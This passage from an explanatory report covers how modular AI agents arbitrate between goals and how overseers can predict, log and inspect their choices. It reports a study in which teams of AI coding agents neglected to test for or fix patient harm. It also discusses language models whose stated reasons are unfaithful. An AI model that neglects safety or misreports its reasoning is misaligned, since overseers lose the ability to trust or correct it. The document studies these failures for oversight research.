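Teams of AI agents provide a rough comparison. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same language model, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was much smaller with two less capable models.

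Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice harm and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Neither safety reviews nor telling every coder to take responsibility reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification. This combination also worked best in a second task, recommending news articles, though the three behaviours accounted for less of the gap there.

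The result is consistent with the argument for giving a safety module authority rather than one vote among many. But separate agents are an imperfect model of modules. These agents had no conflicting goals, and the team failed largely because each agent left safety to the others. The caution module cannot fail that way because it scores every action at every step. It fails when the arbiter gives its scores too little influence. Agents in a team can also explain their concerns in words and work on different files at the same time, while modules exchange numbers and share one body.

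### Which schemes are open to which routes?

In the table, "observed" means experiments have shown the effect with that scheme, and "derived" means the effect follows from the scheme's rules or from related results. "No" means the route does not apply.

| Scheme | Many modules against one | Extreme values for every action | Danger out of view | Controller's or designer's score omits safety | Task policy learns from corrections |
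|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding by loss | No | No | Derived | Observed, when a search set the reward sizes | Derived |
| Adding values | Derived | No | Derived | Derived, if the weights are learned | Derived |
| Protecting the lowest value | No | Derived | Derived | No | Derived |
| Learned selector | No | No | Derived | Lock-in observed, loss of a safety module derived | Derived |
| Strict priority or shield | No | Derived, with a fixed threshold | Observed, with a learned filter | No | Observed |
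| Mixture-of-experts router | Derived, since experts' outputs add up | No | Observed, when researchers restored old routes | Derived | No, since experts share one loss |

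## Can an overseer predict and inspect what the combined agent will do?

An overseer can prevent an override more easily by forecasting when one is likely, and fix one more easily by finding out afterwards why it happened. To forecast or explain an override, the overseer has to know each module well, and also know which module the arbiter will follow in each situation and how often control will pass between modules.

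### Dithering and persistence

An agent dithers when it keeps switching between goals without achieving any of them. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway between a customer and its charger, and follows the higher of two bids. Battery's bid is 0.51 and Deliver's is 0.50, so the robot heads for the charger. One step later, a small error in the battery reading cuts Battery's bid to 0.49, and the robot turns back toward the customer.

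Discounting makes this less likely, because a goal gains value as the agent approaches it. If the customer and the charger are each five steps away and worth 1 on arrival, both have a value of 0.66 when γ is 0.9. After one step towards the charger, the charger is worth 0.73 and the customer 0.59, so an error of 0.02 no longer changes which goal wins.

Humphrys ranks his schemes by "single-mindedness". Raw Q-value bidding is the most single-minded, because one module stays in control and the others cannot make it take even a small detour. The least single-minded are the collective schemes, which consider all the modules together, either by adding their values or by minimising their total loss. These tend to dither because they look for actions that suit most of the modules. W-learning is in between: one module is usually in control, but another takes over when it has enough to lose. Humphrys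 had not tested the two collective schemes, so the ranking was partly a prediction. Adding values later led Laroche's agent to walk into a wall when fruit was two steps away.

A single-minded agent is easier to predict, because the module in charge now will probably still be in charge a moment later, but it is slower to respond to anything new. A designer can add persistence to any bidding scheme by requiring a challenger to beat the current leader by some margin. A margin of 0.05 would keep the robot on its way to the charger. But when the robot meets the crowd, Caution's loss bid is 0.8 and Deliver's is 0.7, so a margin of 0.15 would leave Deliver in charge. It is therefore safer to exempt Caution from the margin.

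### Safe modules can make an unsafe agent

Persistence matters for a second reason, which is that switching can be dangerous even when every controller is safe by itself. Suppose two numbers, x and y, measure how far a robot is from where it should be, and both should be zero. At each step, controller A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Either one alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps, from any starting point. But if the arbiter alternates between them, starting with A, the errors grow:

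(0, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16)

After ten steps the error is 1,024. A always leaves its error in x. A would erase that error on the next step, but B acts instead and doubles it. Likewise, B always leaves its error in y, which B would erase but A doubles. Testing each controller separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal the problem.

The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, meaning that each controller must stay in charge for some number of steps before the arbiter can switch again. Two steps are enough here. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a general rule. Suppose that after t steps under any one controller, an error is at most κρᵗ times its original size. The number κ, which is at least 1, allows for some growth at first, and ρ, which is below 1, is the rate at which the error then shrinks. Each turn in control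 reduces the error if κρ^τ is below 1, so the dwell time τ must satisfy

τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ)

With κ at 4 and ρ at 0.9, the minimum is 14 steps. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the system then stays within fixed bounds for any sequence of controllers the arbiter requests, even with outside disturbances of limited size. The proof needs values of κ and ρ that hold for every controller, which a designer rarely knows for a neural network.

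Their arbiter also avoids unnecessary switches. It chooses controllers at random, favouring those that have performed better so far. A fresh draw at every step would switch between two equally good controllers half the time, so the arbiter compares the current controller's new probability with its old one. If the probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, it keeps the controller with a probability of 0.45/0.50, or 90%. Each controller's overall chance of selection is the same as with fresh draws, but the arbiter switches as rarely as possible.

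The right dwell time depends on the system. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a minimum that depends on both the controller giving up control and the one taking over. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the average time between switches. It predicted that its test system would need an average above 1.30 seconds to remain stable, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. Delays raised the threshold, and according to the paper's formula, continued learning would raise it too.

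A dwell time can also lock out the safety module. If the robot takes ten steps a second, 14 steps last 1.4 seconds, and at 2 metres per second it would travel 2.8 metres before Caution could take over. The designer can let Caution interrupt at any time and make it keep control for longer afterwards. Deliver's interrupted turn may have multiplied the error by as much as κ, so Caution has to keep control until κ²ρ^τ is below 1, which takes 27 steps with the same numbers. Ju and colleagues' humanoid avoids the problem more simply by never returning to an earlier policy, so it switches at most twice.

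### What separate tests can establish

Testing a module alone shows what it proposes in the tested states and whether it can control the body safely by itself. It also shows the module's Q-values, which are its bids if the arbiter compares raw Q-values. It can't show loss bids, because those depend on the other modules, so adding a well-tested module to a well-tested agent can change which module wins. Humphrys imagines a collection of modules whose bids are low until a new module arrives, and then all rise.

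Testing modules separately also covers the wrong states. A module running alone meets situations that its own actions lead to, but in a combined agent it often takes over in situations that another module created. *Auditability Is Not One Property* gives an example from CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. One trained policy pushed left about half the time in states from its own episodes, but 4,994 times in 5,000 states from another policy's episodes. The second policy pushed right every time in the first one's states, and watching either policy alone would not have revealed this behavior.

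Testing modules separately is a good way to reject bad ones, but only tests of the assembled agent, with the arbiter it will use, can show how it behaves. A designer would have to repeat those tests after changing any module, reward scale or arbiter setting.

### Maps of who wins where

Humphrys calls the module that leads in a given state its "owner". An overseer can draw a map of the owners, which is a compact way to inspect an arbiter. Here is one for a delivery robot whose modules' bids depend on the distance to the nearest person and on whether the parcel is late:

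| Nearest person | Parcel on time (Deliver bids 0.3) | Parcel late (Deliver bids 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre (Caution bids 0.8) | Caution | Caution |
| 3 metres (Caution bids 0.5) | Caution | Deliver |
| 10 metres (Caution bids 0.1) | Deliver | Deliver |

The map clearly shows that the robot is less careful when it is late, which an overseer might miss in hours of video. But it doesn't show how often each situation comes up, so although Humphrys's predator module had control in 63% of the states, it may have been in control for much more or less than 63% of the time.

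Maps also become unreadable as the number of states grows, and the house robot had about 1.2 million states. Humphrys found that the learned solutions were far better than his hand-written program but "difficult to visualise or translate into a concise set of instructions".

A designer can instead write the arbiter as a short list of rules. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues did this for video games in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026). A language model drafted the rules and a separate reward for each skill, and neural networks learned the skills. No two rules can apply at once, so an overseer can trace every choice of skill to one rule. The agents learned a wider range of skills than ordinary agents, which mostly practised whatever scored best, such as shooting enemies in the submarine game Seaquest.

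Fixed rules are awkward when several skills suit the same situation. A submarine that is low on oxygen and close to an enemy could surface or shoot, and writing a rule for every such combination would soon make the rule set very long. Emunds and colleagues therefore tested a second version, in which the rules narrow the options and the agent chooses among them using learned Q-values. An overseer can then see which skills the rules allowed, but not why the agent chose one of them. In both versions the skills themselves are opaque networks, and the agents received lists of objects and their positions instead of having to find them in an image.

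### Logs of bids and winners

A log complements the map of what the arbiter would do by recording what it did. A useful log would include each module's proposal and bid at every step, the winner, and the action the body finally carried out, in case a shield changed it. The losing bids are worth keeping because they reveal near misses. If Caution wins at one crowd by 0.80 to 0.79, nothing bad happens, but the overseer learns that the robot would have gone through if the parcel had been slightly later.

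An arbiter that blends proposals can record the weight it gives each one, but these weights may explain less of the agent's behavior than they seem to. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, each controller's weight is an explicit number. However, all four controllers also receive signals from a central network, and the agent draws its final action at random around the blended one. An overseer who saw in a log that the "avoid" controller had 99% of the weight could not tell from this how much the central network had shaped that controller's proposal.

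*Auditability Is Not One Property* kept unusually thorough logs, recording at each step whether the rules from its eight policies agreed, conflicted or did not cover the situation, and which policy's rule the agent followed. In CartPole, rules covered 20,240 of 20,596 steps and conflicted on only 75. The software also linked the records cryptographically to expose any later edit. When the researcher changed a single reward in a copy, the checker rejected the copy at the first step. This check cannot show that the original records were accurate.

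This transparency reduced performance considerably. The rule-based agent kept the pole up for an average of 206 steps out of 500, compared with 331 for the typical single policy and all 500 when the outputs of the eight networks were averaged. But the averaged output did not show which policy was responsible for an action or whether any of the others would have chosen a different one.

### Splitting a choice into reasons

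When an arbiter adds values, an overseer can see how much each objective contributed to a choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions by taking the difference for each objective c:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose the delivery robot has four modules and goes around a crowd instead of through it. The differences might be:

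| Module | Around minus Through |
|---|---|
| Caution | +0.5 |
| Courtesy | +0.2 |
| Deliver | −0.2 |
| Battery | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.4 |

With a dozen objectives such a table would be hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 0.3 and Caution's advantage of 0.5 outweighs them alone, so the short explanation is that the robot went around for safety.

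This method suits only arbiters that add values. Under loss bidding, the two-module robot waits at the crowd. Waiting instead of going around lowers Deliver's value by 0.5 and raises Caution's by only 0.3, so the differences would add up in favour of going around. The bids explain that arbiter's choice.

The modules' values also have to describe what the agent will actually do. In one of Juozapaitis and colleagues' tests, an agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the separate values showed that the gold module predicted the agent would collect some gold first if the episode continued. As with the modules in Laroche's attractors, this prediction was calculated as if the agent would take the actions that module rated highest from then on. The agent never collected the gold, so the explanation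 was wrong as a forecast, although it helped the researchers find the fault.

Their remedy is to update every module with the action a⁺ that has the highest total in the next state:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q_c(s, a) + η [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) ]

They prove that this converges to the best overall policy and to the correct values for each objective when the values are stored in tables. Sarsa's values would be slightly off for this purpose because they include the effects of the random moves an agent makes while exploring. The update also uses the arbiter's preferred action even if something else changes the action the agent takes. The modular form of Virtual Sarsa, which might stop modules from learning to avoid a shield, works in much the same way.

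These explanations seem to help people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested them on 124 non-experts, using a bar for each type of reward alongside heat maps of what the agent was attending to. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the bars improved understanding in that experiment. They also ran two studies in which participants had to work out the priorities of agents that drove on a motorway or played Pac-Man. The bars helped in both. Showing the agent in situations where its choice mattered most helped in Pac-Man, and combining this with the bars was useful when two priorities were close.

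Reading the reward function would have been a poor way to predict the agent's behavior. In Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man, an ordinary pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but the agent with the standard rewards concentrated on pills because there were so many of them.

However, identifying an agent's priorities is easier than predicting its next action. Septon and colleagues' agents learned each objective's values separately, the same method that failed in the treasure example. Their bars accurately show the values the arbiter added, but not necessarily the rewards the agent later received. Other displays have been tested less. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) describes a method that draws each subtask's Q-values as a heat map over the environment, but notes that the heat maps are hard to interpret and that the method's developers did not evaluate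 them with users.

### Do the records match the behaviour?

*Auditability Is Not One Property* tested whether similar records mean similar behaviour. It divided each of CartPole's four measurements into four ranges, giving 256 possible situations. A policy got a rule for a situation if it had taken the same action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of occasions. Two of the eight policies both had rules for 77 situations, and their rules agreed in all of them.

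On 10,000 fresh states, the two policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they had picked between the two possible actions at random. One likely reason is that the situations were too coarse, so two policies could share a rule for a situation and still differ in most of the states it contained. The other is the lopsided behaviour in each other's states. An overseer who had compared only the rules would have wrongly concluded that the policies were nearly interchangeable.

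In the Acrobot results, the confidence scheme did worse than random choice with one set of rules and better with another. The first set came from training, when the policies sometimes tried actions other than their preferred ones. The finished policies always took their preferred actions, so the researcher rebuilt the rules to match. The usual summary figures did not reveal the mismatch, because both sets covered about 95% of steps and their rules conflicted almost equally often.

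Records can become less reliable if they feed back into training. In another experiment, the policies could take only the actions that their own rules allowed, and the software rebuilt the rules from the results every 50 episodes. The share of steps covered by rules rose from 48% to 76% on average, but agreement between the rules and the network on those steps fell from 89% to 68%. About two-thirds of the evidence for the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced, and the software never withdrew a rule.

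This is a small study by one researcher, with eight policies for each of two toy tasks. The 51.4% figure comes from a single pair of policies, and defining situations more finely might have given a better match. The study still shows that complete records and similar rules do not guarantee similar behaviour. The paper recommends reporting six properties separately, including whether the log is intact, how much of the behaviour the rules cover, and whether policies act alike in new states.

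### Looking for hazards in advance

One method safety engineers use to find dangers before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed. It treats accidents as failures of control, not just as chains of broken parts. For each control action, an analyst asks whether harm could follow if the system fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

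A single neural network has no separate control actions to ask about. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, get around this by dividing the mission into phases. Their simulated delivery drone, which one network controls, has three: flying to the forest, avoiding obstacles and landing. They tested the second phase in different winds:

| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that avoided the obstacle |
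|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Even with no wind, the drone sometimes came closer to a tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the flight paths showed but the success rate did not. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. That seems generous, because they ran about 20 flights per condition, and a drone that crashed 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures and cannot guarantee finding every hazard.

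The original form of STPA fits a modular agent better, because each handover by the arbiter is a control action. An analyst can ask what happens if the arbiter fails to choose Caution, chooses it on an empty pavement, chooses it too late, or drops it too soon. The third question applies directly to the blind corner. The analyst still has to think of that case, but doesn't have to guess where in a network the decision happens.

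### A person as one of the candidates

An overseer can also take part in the arbitration. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained an arbiter for a robot arm that a person steers by remote control. The robot has a policy for reaching each object on a table but isn't told which object the person wants. The arbiter blends the person's commands with the robot's, weighting them according to how much the policies disagree.

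Each policy contributes a bell-shaped curve of directions, centred on the one it prefers, and the arbiter's training software adds the curves together. If the sum has one peak, the policies agree. This happens close to an obstacle, when they all steer away from it. If it has several peaks, the robot has reached a point where someone must decide, such as whether to pass the obstacle on the left or the right. The training reward depends on which case applies:

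- With several peaks, the arbiter loses reward for departing from the person's command.
- With one peak, it loses reward for departing from the policy for the object that the person turned out to want.

It also gains reward for reaching the object and loses some for collisions. After training, the arm followed the person more closely at the decision points and the robot's policies more closely near the obstacle.

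The tests used simple programs in place of people. One that misjudged the object's position succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts without help and in 8 with the arbiter. Another, which headed straight for the object and ignored the obstacle, had seven collisions without help and two with the arbiter. Real people may react differently. In earlier studies cited by Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, users fought against unwanted help, and some preferred to stay in control even if the task took longer.

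Disagreement between policies is a sensible reason to consult a person, but how useful it is depends on the policies. A person consulted at every conflict would have had to decide fewer than 1 step in 200 in CartPole, but 9 in 10 in Acrobot. The signal also fails when every policy makes the same mistake. If none of them detects a child behind a parked van, they all agree, and the person who has seen the child has the least influence. Anyone who shares control in this way therefore needs a stop button that bypasses the blend.

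### Is a single policy easier to oversee?

A single policy is easier to test in one respect, because the network the designer tests is the one that will run. No arbiter can change its behaviour later, and there is no handover between controllers that engineers have checked only separately. The policy may still behave very differently in two similar situations, but testing it in both will reveal that.

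Inspection is harder, since a single network has no named parts with bids to log. *TalkToAgent* (2025) partly makes up for this after training. It gives a language model the code of the reward function that trained a controller and asks it to split the reward into components, one for each objective. An overseer can then see what the controller's actions are likely to achieve on each objective. It is easy to check that the components add up to the original reward, but there may be several reasonable ways to split it, and each would give a different explanation. These explanations also describe the consequences of an action, not the calculation that led the network to choose it.

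Unlike a W-value, a language model's output can include reasons in words, but these may not be the real reasons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that training can make this worse, because a reward model that receives only the text may score a plausible explanation higher than a true one. It reports that three methods designed to make stated reasoning more faithful brought only marginal improvements, which did not carry over to other tests.

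Researchers can check a model's stated reasons against other evidence. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for models that decide whether to intervene. It cuts the reasoning short or replaces it with filler to see whether the decision changes, and it compares the model's stated type of intervention with the type represented in its internal activity. It also tries rewarding a correct decision with 1.3 points instead of 1 if finishing the reasoning changed the outcome. This bonus encourages the model to use its reasoning, but a model can depend on reasoning that misdescribes its motives.

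The bids in a modular agent don't have this weakness, because the arbiter acts on them directly. If Caution's bid had been higher, the robot would have waited. If Caution is a neural network and bids 0.1 in front of a crowd, an overseer can see from the log that the low bid let Deliver win. But to find out why Caution bid so little, the overseer will have to study its network with the same tools that researchers use on a single policy, such as circuit tracing.
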